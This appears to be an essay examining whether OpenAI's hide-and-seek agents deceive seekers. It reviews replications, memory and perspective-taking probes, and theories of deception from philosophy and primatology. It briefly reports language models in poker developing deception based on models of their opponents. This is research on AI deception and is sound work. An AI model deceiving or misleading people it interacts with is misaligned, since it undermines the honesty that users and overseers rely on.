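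The *SRL* researchers used the same network, game settings and learning settings as Baker and colleagues. They first tried existing open-source training systems, but none could handle the necessary batch size. Their own system reached ramp defence up to three times faster than OpenAI's Rapid when it ran the agents' policies on CPUs, and up to five times faster when it ran them on GPUs. They couldn't run Rapid themselves, so they could compare their system only with OpenAI's published figures.

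This still required a lot of hardware. The smallest version used four A100s, which are data-centre graphics processors, to update the network. When the policies ran on ordinary processors, it also needed about 1,900 processor cores to play the games. The researchers made the task harder by doubling the size of the play area without lengthening the episodes. With the same hardware, the agents took almost twice as long to learn ramp defence. The largest run used more than 15,000 cores and 32 A100s, and halved that time.

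*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* reports the same four phases in a simpler game, set in the quadrant arena with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Agents can lock the ramp, unlike in OpenAI's quadrant version. The paper's method, SACL, needed half as many samples as ordinary self-play with the same learning algorithm.

SACL reduces the practice agents need by starting many games partway through. It stores situations from earlier games and returns to those where the critic's predictions are changing quickly or are still uncertain. It often started the hiders inside the room, near the box, while they were learning to build, and the seekers close to the walls while they were learning to use the ramp. About 30 per cent of games still began normally, so the agents also practised the complete game.

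The paper explains the advantage with repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors, in which the first player scores only by winning every round. If both play at random, the chance of winning n rounds in a row is 1 in 3ⁿ, or about 1 in 59,000 for ten rounds. If a learner practises the last round first, then the last two, and so on, the practice it needs grows only in proportion to n. Ramp use is similar because it pays off only after several correct steps in a row.

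Another paper, *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021), isolates ramp use. One seeker in the quadrant arena has to reach a hider that never moves. After 25 million time steps, success rates ranged from 6.4 to 99.7 per cent, depending on the training method. In OpenAI's main game, ramp use appeared after about 24 billion time steps, nearly a thousand times as many. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the smaller task has a simpler arena and an opponent that doesn't learn. But they suggest that agents can learn to climb a ramp fairly quickly when the problem stays the same and the training method is good.

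Yi Wu, one of seven authors on OpenAI's paper, also co-wrote all three of these papers, so they are not fully independent of the original research.

### Rebuilds that changed the game

*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* changes the game much more. Its agents move like flying drones, and its rooms have windows. Hiders earn 0.001 points for every frame in which they stay hidden. Seekers earn 0.001 for every frame in which they have hiders in view, and 1 point for crashing into them. The seekers' largest reward is therefore for reaching the hiders, whereas in OpenAI's game they got into the shelter only to see them.

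The hiders learned to drag an object to an opening and close it, similar to how OpenAI's hiders blocked doors. They needed a curriculum of gradually harder arenas, and hiders that trained without one for 3.3 million steps showed no increase in reward. The paper also counts ramp use as achieved, because seekers learned to change height, clear obstacles from the windows and fly in. Flying in is another way to overcome a barrier, but it doesn't show that the seekers discovered how to use a ramp.

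*An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) presents Madrona, a game engine that speeds up simulation by running thousands of copies of a simulated world at once on a graphics processor. Madrona's project page lists a public reimplementation of hide-and-seek. With three hiders and two seekers, it ran at 1.9 million steps per second on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, compared with about 6,900 steps per second for OpenAI's published version on a 32-thread processor.

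From these speeds, Shacklett and colleagues estimate that one card could run the entire progression, about 115 billion steps, in a day and a half. They expect the first shelters and ramp use in under four hours, compared with 40 days for OpenAI's version on their processor. These figures are projections, and Shacklett and colleagues don't report that trained agents went through the phases.

The four-hour estimate also seems to leave out the time for learning. Ramp use appeared after about 100 million episodes, or 24 billion steps, which would take three and a half hours to simulate. In preliminary trials, simulation took up only 54 per cent of the running time, so the total would be closer to six and a half hours. A single desktop computer could still run the early phases.

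Their version also calculates which agents are visible to each other, and uses the result both to mask observations and to decide when a hider counts as seen for rewards. This fits the obvious reading of OpenAI's rules, that a seeker scores when a hider appears in its observations. It's evidence of how later researchers understood the game, but OpenAI's own code may handle the details differently.

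*A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) uses hide-and-seek to test searching and doesn't try to reproduce OpenAI's strategies. It presents a simulator for problems such as search and rescue, ecological surveys and finding smuggled drugs. Up to 20 searchers look for hiders that can stand still, move at random or try to escape.

None of these works reports box surfing or surf defence. The evidence for those two phases comes from several of OpenAI's own training runs. They appeared with full variety, in both one-against-one settings with walls, and when each agent had its own policy. They could be harder to reproduce elsewhere than the first four phases. Box surfing took more than three times as many episodes as ramp defence, and it depends on a movement force that still works when an agent is standing on a box. A rebuild with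 different physics, such as the one by Shacklett and colleagues, might not allow box surfing unless its designers copied that detail.

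## What tests showed about the agents' memory of hidden things

To mislead a seeker on purpose, a hider would need some grasp of what the seeker sees or expects, and several definitions of deception require an intention or belief of that kind. Watching the game can't show whether the hiders have this, because even locking the ramps may be just a trained habit. Researchers can instead test the trained networks outside the game or look for the information in the numbers inside them, and Baker and colleagues did some of both.

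### Five tasks outside the game

Baker and colleagues gave the hide-and-seek agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, observations and actions as in the game. In four of them, the agent kept learning, and they tested whether it learned faster or ended up better than two baseline agents that lacked its experience of the game. One baseline started with random parameters, and the other had trained on count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching rarely visited states. The researchers ran each test three times, except Construction From Blueprint, which they ran six times because its results varied more.

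| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear, then report how many went left | Slightly worse than exploration training |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order that the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both baselines |
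| Construction From Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slightly slower |

Lock and Return and Sequential Lock both require memory for places. In Lock and Return, the agent earns 5 points for locking the box, then 1 point for every time step it spends back at its starting point. The agent observes its own position, so to return it has to remember its starting coordinates while it searches the rooms. In Sequential Lock, four boxes can be locked only in a set order, which is one of 24 possible orders. The agent has to remember which boxes it has tried and use ramps to move between rooms without doors.

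Baker and colleagues also tested agents from each of the six phases. In Lock and Return, performance rose with every phase, and agents from the last phase did 20 per cent better than agents from the first. The game seems to train memory for places, which makes sense because hiders have to deal with scattered boxes and ramps in 96 steps.

Shelter Construction is the closest of the five tests to hiding, because the agent has to shield a cylinder from every side, much as hiders shield themselves from seekers. The program draws 100 rays from the walls of the room towards the cylinder, and at each step the agent loses 0.001 points for every ray that reaches it. Over 150 steps, the agent loses 15 points if the cylinder stays fully exposed and none if it stays fully enclosed.

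Agents that had spent most of their training building shelters still learned this more slowly than beginners. If the hiders had learned general rules about what is visible from where, that knowledge should have helped. But they had only ever built shelters to hide their own team, so they may have had the knowledge but been unable to apply it to a cylinder.

### Counting boxes behind a wall

In Object Counting, unlike the other four tests, the agent doesn't act. It is pinned in place while six boxes each move left or right at random and disappear behind a wall. Long after the last box has gone, the agent has to report how many went left, so there are seven possible answers, from zero to six.

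The agent has no action for giving an answer, so Baker and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the answer from the state of the agent's LSTM. They froze the rest of the network so that the test would measure what the agent's memory already holds after hide-and-seek, rather than what the agent could learn with practice. For the untrained baseline, they trained the same kind of classifier on a frozen network with random weights. They needed this baseline because even a random LSTM retains some information about recent observations that a classifier may be able to use.

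Chance accuracy is also higher than it looks. If each box is equally likely to go left or right, exactly three boxes go left in 20 of the 64 outcomes, so a classifier that always predicted three would be right about 31 per cent of the time.

Baker and colleagues present the test as a measure of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) defines it by behaviour, so an agent has object permanence if it acts as though objects still exist when it can't perceive them.

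An agent could pass Object Counting by keeping a tally, adding one whenever a box moves left, without representing any box as still being behind the wall. For comparison, the 2023 paper includes artificial "fraudster" agents, whose sophisticated behaviour looks like object permanence but isn't. A stronger test would require the agent to act on its memory, for instance by fetching a box from behind the correct wall.

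Oddly, agents from the first phase, when hiders only ran and seekers only chased, did extremely well, much better than the baselines and all the later agents. The agents had lost this ability by the time they were building shelters.

Baker and colleagues call the ability transient and don't explain why it disappeared. Agents may benefit from remembering which way an opponent went behind a wall while chasing is common, but have less use for that memory once the hiders shut themselves in with locked boxes. Further training could then overwrite the skill. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the memory test uses boxes rather than fleeing opponents. The agents with more elaborate strategies had worse memory for hidden boxes, so elaborate play is a poor guide to what an agent keeps track of.

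### Entangled skills

Baker and colleagues believe the results were mixed because the agents had learned "entangled" skills, which are hard to separate from the game and adapt to other tasks. OpenAI says the agents can move objects precisely enough to build a shelter, but a little more training isn't enough for them to use that skill in other contexts. The researchers conjecture that hide-and-seek helped on tests where the agents could reuse the network's way of representing objects and rooms, but not on tests where they would have had to reuse a skill.

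This explanation doesn't fit the five results very well. Object Counting requires no skill with objects, and the network was frozen, so the poor result can't be due to difficulty in adapting it. Hide-and-seek training did help in Construction From Blueprint, which consists of moving boxes to exact places.

An appendix to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* suggests a better explanation for the Object Counting results. Among the agents trained on exploration, those that had learned to handle boxes better were worse at counting them. The researchers conjecture that the test measures something not strongly related to navigation or tool use. If so, it also reveals little about what the hide-and-seek agents needed to know to build shelters.

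None of the five tests could show whether hiders represent what seekers can see, because every test puts the agent in the arena alone and sets the entries for hiders to zero. The method used for Object Counting would have worked here too. A classifier could try to predict from a hider's LSTM whether a seeker currently sees the hider, or where a seeker last saw it. The last-seen position would come closer to what the seeker expects. The classifier would have to read the policy's LSTM, since the critic receives hidden positions directly. Baker and colleagues report no such experiment.

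### Does a hider register that it is visible?

Another group, Chen, Song and colleagues, asked a similar question in a simpler game in *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019). They trained a single hider against a seeker that followed fixed rules. The seeker approached the hider if it could see it; otherwise, it went to the hider's last known position and then patrolled the arena. The hider received only a first-person image covering 120 degrees and had no memory. It gained 0.001 points for each step it survived and lost 1 point when caught, so the standard game had no direct penalty for being seen.

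After training, Chen and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that tries to extract one fact from a network's internal activity. Here the fact was whether the seeker could see the hider at that moment. They did this for seven versions of the game and compared each trained network with an untrained one:

| Version | Games without capture | Probe accuracy, trained | Probe accuracy, untrained |
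|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45% | 75% | 64% |
| Faster hider | 34% | 78% | 60% |
| Slower hider | 1% | 81% | 69% |
| Seeker searches at random | 23% | 95% | 65% |
| Random search and random layout | 18% | 95% | 71% |
| Extra reward for staying unseen | 19% | 95% | 66% |
| Extra reward and faster hider | 33% | 63% | 60% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that hiders learn to recognize whether they are visible, and do so best when they have a moderate disadvantage. This is plausible, since a hider that can outrun the seeker doesn't need to know much about the seeker. But the evidence that a moderate disadvantage works best is a curve fitted to seven points, and the slower hider, which almost never escaped, gave better probe results than the standard one.

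I'd be more careful about the 95 per cent figures than they are.

An unobstructed line of sight between two agents works in both directions, and this seeker heads for the hider as soon as the hider comes into view. A hider that can see the seeker is therefore often visible to it, so the probe could be right most of the time even if the network had only learned to recognize seekers. The three versions that reached 95 per cent also had the networks that recognized the seeker best, at about 96 per cent.

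Accuracy was lowest for two hiders that were often in situations where only one agent could see the other. The standard hider tended to turn its back and run, so the seeker could see it but it couldn't see the seeker. The faster hider with the extra reward often watched the seeker without being in its view, and its network did only 3 points better than an untrained one. Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for these one-sided cases. Those figures would show whether the network represents the seeker's view or just the seeker.

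That last hider's behaviour is more suggestive than its probe result. It gained an extra 0.001 points for each step out of the seeker's sight and lost 0.001 for each step in it, which is close to OpenAI's rule. It learned to approach the seeker from behind and keep watching it from there, so its movements depended on which way the seeker was facing. But it had no memory, so it couldn't keep track of what the seeker had seen earlier, and Chen and colleagues attribute many of its failures to that.

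### Food that a rival can or can't see

*EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for artificial agents, summarizes two levels of visual perspective-taking that psychologists distinguish. Level 1 is knowing that someone can see a thing, and Level 2 is knowing how it looks to them. Representing a false belief is a further step, because the other person's belief differs from reality.

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) tested the first level with a task based on experiments with chimpanzees. A learning agent, the subordinate, shares a small grid with one piece of food and a dominant agent that doesn't learn. The subordinate gets 1,000 points for eating the food if the dominant can't see it, and loses 1,000 if the dominant can. Each step costs 0.1 points. Both agents see 180 degrees, so to tell whether the dominant can see the food, the subordinate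 has to combine the dominant's position, the direction it faces and the position of the food.

After 20 million steps of training, Labash and colleagues tested the agents on every possible starting arrangement. The best agent took the food 93.38 per cent of the time when it was safe and left it alone 99.3 per cent of the time when it wasn't. This agent both saw and moved relative to its own body. The other combinations, which used a fixed map for vision, movement or both, did worse, and one took the safe food only 32.59 per cent of the time.

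The researchers also trained simple classifiers on each layer of the networks to tell whether the dominant saw the food. The classifiers succeeded with three of the four kinds of agent. The information became easier to extract in the deeper layers, up to around the LSTM, which suggests that the network calculated it from the raw input.

Labash and colleagues call this only "level 0" perspective-taking, because their agents needed thousands of episodes of the same task, while children and chimpanzees solve such tasks without training. Their grid also had no obstacles, so the agent never had to work out whether a wall blocked the dominant agent's view.

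The experiment does make it more likely that OpenAI's hiders registered whether a seeker could see them. Their reward depended on another agent's view in much the same way, and their observations included the seeker's position and orientation whenever it was in view. But a hider could know what a seeker sees now without representing what the seeker remembers or expects.

### Opponents' goals and beliefs

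More recent experiments suggest that agents learn about others when the knowledge is useful. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents with memory to cook soup with partners of varying speed. Some agents could decide which job the partner did. In tests with 46 partners in five kitchens, probes could extract the partner's speed from these agents' memory, and did so more accurately as the episode went on. The probes did much worse with agents that could not decide the partner's job.

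By that logic, OpenAI's hiders had a reason to represent whether a seeker could see them, but little reason to represent what the seeker expected, because a closed shelter works whatever the seeker expects.

Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, gave an agent a module that predicts where its opponent is heading. Two agents competed for food on a grid where each could see only its surroundings. On the map with scattered food, successfully trained agents with the module earned 95 to 99.9 per cent of what evenly matched play would give, while agents without it earned 77 to 88 per cent. The advantage disappeared against an opponent that always had the agent's position and pursued the agent. There is little to predict about the goal of such an opponent, or of a seeker.

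Agents don't always learn to remember hidden facts, even in a game that depends on them. *SkyNet* (2026) describes an agent for a card game with face-down cards, and tests how well a probe of the agent's network can predict the total value of the opponent's hidden cards. It reports the results as R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. The ordinary agent's network never scored above 0. A version with additional training on prediction reached 0.168, which is still low. An opponent's beliefs about the hidden cards would be harder to represent than the cards themselves.

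Most of the work on beliefs concerns language models, which, unlike OpenAI's agents, learned from human writing. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language models playing poker developed models of their opponents only when they had a memory that lasted from hand to hand, and only those players used deception based on such models. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) warns against inferring from good results that a player has a model of its opponent. One language model forecast its opponent's moves accurately when the researchers described the opponent to it, but its error more than quadrupled without the description.

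Finding a belief inside a network doesn't show that the network acts on it. In experiments reported in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers located language models' beliefs about a game and then altered the models' internal activity to push them towards other beliefs. The models' final actions changed only weakly. If a probe of OpenAI's hiders found a record of where a seeker last saw them, researchers would likewise have to change that record and check whether the hiders then behaved differently.

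## Hiding and deceiving in philosophy and animal behaviour

A seeker's memory matters because a hider can be hidden in three ways. The seeker may not see the hider, may not know where it is, or may wrongly believe it is somewhere else. When children play, these usually go together, because a child behind a curtain is out of sight and hopes that nobody will think of the curtain. In OpenAI's game, a hider can be hidden in one way but not another, and earlier writers on deception disagree about which of the three count as deception.

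### Not seen, not known, or wrongly placed

Suppose that four rooms open off a corridor. One hider sits in one of them, and a seeker in the corridor can't see it. The hider could have got there in three ways:

- **Case A, no trace.** The hider slips into a room while the seeker faces the other way, and disturbs nothing. The seeker has no reason to prefer any room, so it gives each a probability of 1/4.
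- **Case B, a sealed shelter.** The hider blocks the doorway of its room with locked boxes, in plain view. The seeker gives that room a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01.
- **Case C, a decoy.** The hider blocks the doorway of an empty room and sits in a corner of another. The seeker gives the empty room 0.97 and each of the others, including the right one, 0.01.

Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is the sum of −p·log₂(p) over the four rooms. It is 2 bits in case A, as much as two yes-or-no questions can settle, and about 0.24 bits in both case B and case C. The last two match because entropy measures how spread out a belief is, not whether the belief is right. Telling a sealed shelter from a decoy requires q, the probability the seeker gives to the correct room. The seeker learns −log₂(q) bits when it finds out the truth.

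| Case | Probability of the right room | Uncertainty | Learned from the truth | Rooms searched on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no trace | 0.25 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2.5 |
| B, sealed shelter | 0.97 | 0.24 bits | 0.04 bits | 1 |
| C, decoy | 0.01 | 0.24 bits | 6.6 bits | 3 |

The last column assumes that the seeker can enter every room and searches the most likely one first. If the hider leaves a decoy, the seeker wastes one visit and then needs two more on average to find the hider among three equally likely rooms. A decoy therefore adds only half a visit on average compared with leaving no trace.

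The game pays the hider the same in all three cases, as long as no seeker sees it.

The shelters Baker and colleagues describe resemble case B. A seeker outside can see a closed ring of boxes, and after the first 100 million episodes it brings a ramp to that ring. The probabilities assume an ideal observer who has played often enough to know what a closed ring means. Nobody has measured what the seekers' networks represent, so a real seeker might only have a habit of approaching rings of boxes. Either way, the shelter reveals the hiders' location.

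### Keeping someone from a truth

In 1977, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed one of the broadest accounts of deception, which James Edwin Mahon sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). They call deception positive when a person gains a false belief or keeps one they would otherwise have given up, and negative when a person loses a true belief or never gets the chance to acquire it. The deceiver can either bring about each of these four results (commission) or let it happen (omission), which makes eight kinds of deception.

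In Mahon's example of negative deception by commission, someone hides a section of a newspaper so that another person won't read about a distant earthquake. The other person then lacks a true belief about the earthquake but has no false one. In the version by omission, someone who knows about the earthquake doesn't mention it.

Case A fits the newspaper example well. The seeker would have learned which room the hider was in if it had seen the hider go in, and the hider prevented that. Case C is positive deception.

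The sealed shelter is harder to classify because we must first identify which truth the seeker misses. The seeker knows the hiders are inside and lacks only details, such as which corner each one is standing in and which way it is facing. This is more like locking the newspaper in a drawer while the other person watches. They can't read it, but they know where it is and that someone is keeping it from them. Chisholm and Feehan's account allows for negative deception about such details, but it would then also count a closed bathroom door as deceiving people.

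Chisholm and Feehan hold that people can deceive unintentionally, so their account doesn't exclude the bathroom door for lack of an intention to deceive. This makes the account unusually easy to apply to the hiders, since nobody has to establish what a hider intends, but it also counts almost any barrier as deceptive.

### Hiding the real and showing the false

Writers on military deception also count hiding as deception. Barton Whaley, who studied deception in war, divided it into hiding the real and showing the false in his 1982 essay *Towards a General Theory of Deception*. EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project on Russian disinformation, summarizes the essay as six tricks, each of which does one or the other. Whaley also wrote about deception with J. Bowyer Bell in *Cheating and Deception* (1982).

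The three ways of hiding the real are making a thing invisible (masking), disguising it (repackaging), and confusing whoever is looking (dazzling). The three ways of showing the false are mimicking something else, inventing something that doesn't exist, and drawing attention elsewhere (decoying).

A wall of boxes literally masks the hiders from a seeker on the floor. The shelter therefore counts as deception on this scheme, because hiding the real is one of the scheme's two kinds of deception. A hider with a decoy would use both kinds, masking itself in one room and showing something false in another.

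The hiders' shelter differs from familiar military examples of masking, such as a camouflage net over a gun, which is meant to keep the enemy from learning that the gun is there. The shelter works like a concrete bunker. A bunker also blocks the enemy's view of the soldiers inside, but everyone can see the bunker, and it protects the soldiers because shells don't get through.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989), an officer planning to use Whaley's tricks must first decide what the enemy should perceive, then choose what to hide and what to show instead. The false picture has to be simple, consistent and credible, and the enemy must be able to confirm it from other sources. By contrast, a hider that builds a closed shelter doesn't need the seeker to believe a false picture.

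EU vs Disinfo's own example of masking also depends on what the audience believes. A news item reported that a former German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, had called Russia's annexation of Crimea legitimate, but left out that he chaired a Russian state-controlled oil company. The omission hides a real fact, but it works because readers wrongly take him for a disinterested judge. Hiding the real and showing the false are therefore hard to separate here, whereas they are easy to separate in the sealed shelter, where nothing false replaces what the wall covers.

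Others besides soldiers use the two-part division. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a report on human performance research, divides deception into dissimulation (hiding or withholding information) and simulation (putting out misleading information). It adds that the types of deception have at best a family resemblance, so they may not all share any single feature. On that view, it would be a mistake to expect one test to settle whether the shelter counts as deception.

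### A baboon behind a rock

Primatologists had to decide what counts as deception without being able to ask the animals what they meant. Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, asked 115 primatologists for observations and sorted the 75 records they received into five main classes and 13 subclasses, based on what each act achieved. The first class is concealment, and its first subclass is "hiding from view", in which an animal screens an object, part of its body or its whole body from another.

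The best-known record in that subclass comes from Hans Kummer, who was watching a resting group of hamadryas baboons. An adult female took 20 minutes to shift about two metres, without getting up, until she was behind a rock about 50 centimetres high. There she began to groom a young male, which the group's leader often didn't tolerate. From a cliff above them, Kummer judged that the leader could see the female's tail, back and the top of her head, but not her arms or face. The young male was bending down out of sight.

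The hiders' shelter exactly fits the category "hiding from view" in terms of what the act achieves. But Whiten and Byrne also say that to call something concealment, an observer has to judge that the other animal doesn't know where the concealed thing is, and a seeker outside a sealed shelter can know where the hiders are.

Their general definition of tactical deception fits even less well. It covers an animal's rare use of a normal act outside its usual context, in a way that a familiar companion is likely to misread to the actor's advantage. In one example, a baboon being chased stopped and stared at the horizon as if it had spotted a predator, and its pursuer stopped to look too. This works because baboons usually stare like that for a good reason. The hiders have no separate, honest use of shelter-building to exploit. They build shelters in episode after episode, and a seeker that takes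 a closed ring of boxes for a shelter is correct.

The baboon is a stronger case of deception than the hiders mainly because of what she left in view, rather than because of the rock. She let the leader see that she was there and hid only what she was doing. If he gave it any thought, he probably took her to be resting, which was false. The part of her he could see helped to mislead him, whereas the visible part of the hiders' shelter gives a seeker accurate information.

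Whiten and Byrne separate what an act achieves from what the animal has to represent to do it. The female baboon adjusted her posture to the leader's view, so they think she acted on a target-centred rule, which depends on what the other animal can see. An agent-centred rule is simpler and refers only to the animal itself. They contrast her with a male chimpanzee that was courting a female when an older male came round the corner. The courting male dropped his hands over his erection. He could have done this by following the agent-centred rule "put hand in front of penis", without representing what the older male saw.

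A closed shelter can't show which kind of rule the hiders use, because it blocks the view from every side and the hiders don't have to change anything when a seeker moves. The movable shields that some lone hiders used would be more informative. If a hider moved its box when a seeker came closer but left it alone when the seeker was facing away, that would be some evidence of a target-centred rule.

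The psychologist Roger Thomas rejected evidence of this kind altogether. In *Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts*, a commentary on Whiten and Byrne's article, he argued that stories about single events have two flaws. First, one can never be sure that the observer saw everything relevant. The baboon staring at the horizon may really have seen something, or mistaken a rock for a predator, in which case it deceived nobody. Second, the descriptions tend to contain the conclusion. If an observer reports that two chimpanzees were "courting each other surreptitiously", whatever they do next will naturally look like deception.

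A simulation largely removes the first flaw, since the program can record every position, action and observation in as many episodes as the researchers like. It doesn't remove the second. Thomas objects even to the word "chase", because it implies what the runner intends, and would prefer "runs behind". By his standard, "hider", "seeker" and "shelter" also imply too much. A neutral description would be that agents rewarded for staying out of view move boxes into a ring and remain inside.

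### Chimpanzees that took the unseen route

An experiment can avoid both flaws. In *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2006), eight chimpanzees competed with a human for pieces of banana. The human sat in a transparent booth with one piece on his left and one on his right, and the chimpanzee started opposite him. In preliminary trials, the chimpanzees learned that he would pull the food away when they went for it. In the tests, they chose which side to approach, and one side was always harder for him to watch.

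Each chimpanzee had ten trials in each of six conditions with the human present. The percentages are averages over the eight animals and include only the trials in which they went for the food.

| Test | The less visible side | Hidden approaches | Chimpanzees that hid on their first approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behind the human's back | 81.4% | 6 of 8 |
| 1 | The side his chest faced while he looked the other way | 66.7% | 6 of 8 |
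| 2 | Behind his back, repeated | 79.2% | 5 of 8 |
| 2 | Behind an opaque barrier instead of a transparent one | 70.5% | 7 of 8 |
| 3 | Behind two opaque barriers instead of none | 79.6% | 6 of 8 |
| 3 | Behind a solid barrier instead of one with a gap | 77% | 7 of 8 |

Seven of the eight hid more often than chance over all six conditions. The exception, an adult male called Robert, tended to beg for the food or put on a display in front of the human instead.

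The preference for the opaque barrier wasn't statistically significant for the group as a whole. It became significant only when the researchers excluded two chimpanzees that had avoided the opaque barrier in every trial, even with no human in the room.

Hare and colleagues were most struck by detours in which a chimpanzee first moved one to three metres away from the food, in view of the human, and then returned to it out of his sight. Six chimpanzees did this in the first test and five in the second, in about 15 per cent of the trials. None did it when the human had left the room, or in the third test, where the barriers already hid the start of the approach. Hare and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees were trying to hide their attempt to hide.

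They are less sure what to call it. A chimpanzee that goes behind a barrier may only be withholding information, while one that starts by walking away may be giving false information about where it is going. They suggest an intermediate level, "active concealment", in which an animal blocks a competitor's access to information. Of the older terms, this is the closest to what the hiders do.

Even so, the chimpanzees needed the human not to notice their approach, because he would have pulled the banana away. A sealed shelter works even if the seekers know the hiders are inside.

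### How far simple rules can go

Critics of such experiments reply that the animals may be following learned rules without understanding what others see. A chimpanzee might have learned that food is easier to get when it can't see a rival's face. It would then go behind a barrier to avoid seeing the human, and the human would lose sight of it as a side effect.

Hare and colleagues reply that the chimpanzees preferred the solid barrier to the one with a gap, although they could have kept the human's face out of sight behind either. The chimpanzees also hid from the first trial onwards, so they are unlikely to have learned to do so during the experiment. In the conditions where hiding never got them the food, they hid somewhat less often (66 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent where it did), but they still preferred to hide. A follow-up by Melis, Call and Tomasello (2006), *Chimpanzees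 (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others*, also tested sound. While the human looked away, the chimpanzees had to reach for the food through either a quiet tunnel or one that made a loud noise when it opened. They favoured the quiet one, which a rule about faces does not explain.

Other primates may need less understanding to hide what they do. Overduin-de Vries et al. (2015), in *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, studied how macaques keep their mating from higher-ranking males and found that they used distance rather than visibility. Getting far away from a rival is less demanding than getting behind a screen, which requires some sense of what the rival can see.

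The most detailed version of the dispute concerns western scrub-jays, which bury food. If another jay watched them do it, they often dig the food up later and hide it elsewhere, which is called re-caching. The bird seems to reason that the onlooker knows where the food is and will steal it.

van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, built a computer model that behaves in the same way without representing what anyone knows. Their "virtual bird" has a fallible memory for places, a level of stress, and one rule that it is supposed to have learned earlier, which is to bury food far from other birds. The rest follows in steps:

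1. An onlooker causes stress, and stress makes the bird bury and re-bury more food while it is being watched.
2. All this activity leaves it with memories of many places that no longer hold any food.
3. When it comes back alone, it therefore searches more empty places.
4. Each failure causes more stress, which makes it re-cache again.

The virtual bird re-cached more after an onlooker had watched it than after it had been alone, and more if the onlooker was dominant. It also moved a larger share of the food it had buried near the onlooker. It no longer remembered having been watched when it did this. Van der Vaart and colleagues had tuned three parameters so that the model matched the real birds, and they claim only that reasoning about minds isn't necessary to produce these results, not that jays lack it.

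Their model predicts that any kind of stress should make jays hide more food. Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested this with eight jays. They let the birds bury peanuts, secretly removed all of them, and then gave the birds 40 more. The jays buried no more than they did when they had nothing to lose. In another experiment, the same jays buried marked peanuts in a single tray, some in front of an onlooker and some in private. They later moved a larger share of the peanuts the onlooker had seen them bury than of those they had buried in private. The model can't easily explain this, since both kinds lay side by side.

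The model may therefore be wrong about jays. It still shows that an animal can appear to be guarding against an informed thief without representing what the thief knows, and the same applies to the hiders.

In one respect, the sceptics' case is much easier to make for the hiders than for any animal. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, object that explanations by learned rules seem ad hoc, because there is rarely any evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn the rules. The hiders clearly had such experiences, since they played 25 million episodes before they built shelters, and every step out of view earned them a point. The chimpanzees, by contrast, hid on their first approach in a situation that was new to them.

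Hiders that learn a habit this way may also come to represent what seekers see. Call and Tomasello (2008) suggest looking at new situations, since a rule about behaviour works only in situations like those where the animal learned it, while an animal that understands what another is trying to do can also cope with unfamiliar ones. The hiders did fairly well in somewhat larger games, but those were still games of hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps.

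### Whether preventing a true belief is enough

Much of the disagreement is about whether preventing someone from learning a truth counts as deceiving them. Chisholm and Feehan say it does, Whaley in effect agrees, and many researchers who study animals talk in the same way. Hall et al., for example, call it deception by omission when a chimpanzee looks away from hidden food, and deception by commission when it deliberately looks at the wrong place.

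Mahon, by contrast, argues in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article that keeping someone ignorant isn't deceiving them, because being ignorant differs from being mistaken. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia hasn't made the mistake of someone who believes it is Riga. In his view, hiding the newspaper keeps the reader "in the dark" but doesn't deceive them. Chisholm and Feehan themselves admit that Augustine and Aquinas didn't call hiding the truth deception.

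Mahon's own definition is stricter still. A deceiver must intentionally bring about evidence, and the other person must form or keep a false belief on the basis of that evidence. The boxes across the empty room in case C would be evidence of this kind. The philosopher Thomas Carson similarly defines deception as roughly "intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs" in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*.

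Joseph Ellin takes a position in between. In a passage quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, he counts deliberately withholding information as deception if it leads the other person to a false conclusion. This would distinguish Kummer's baboon from OpenAI's hiders, because the leader may well have concluded that the female was only resting, while a seeker looking at a sealed shelter has no false conclusion to draw.

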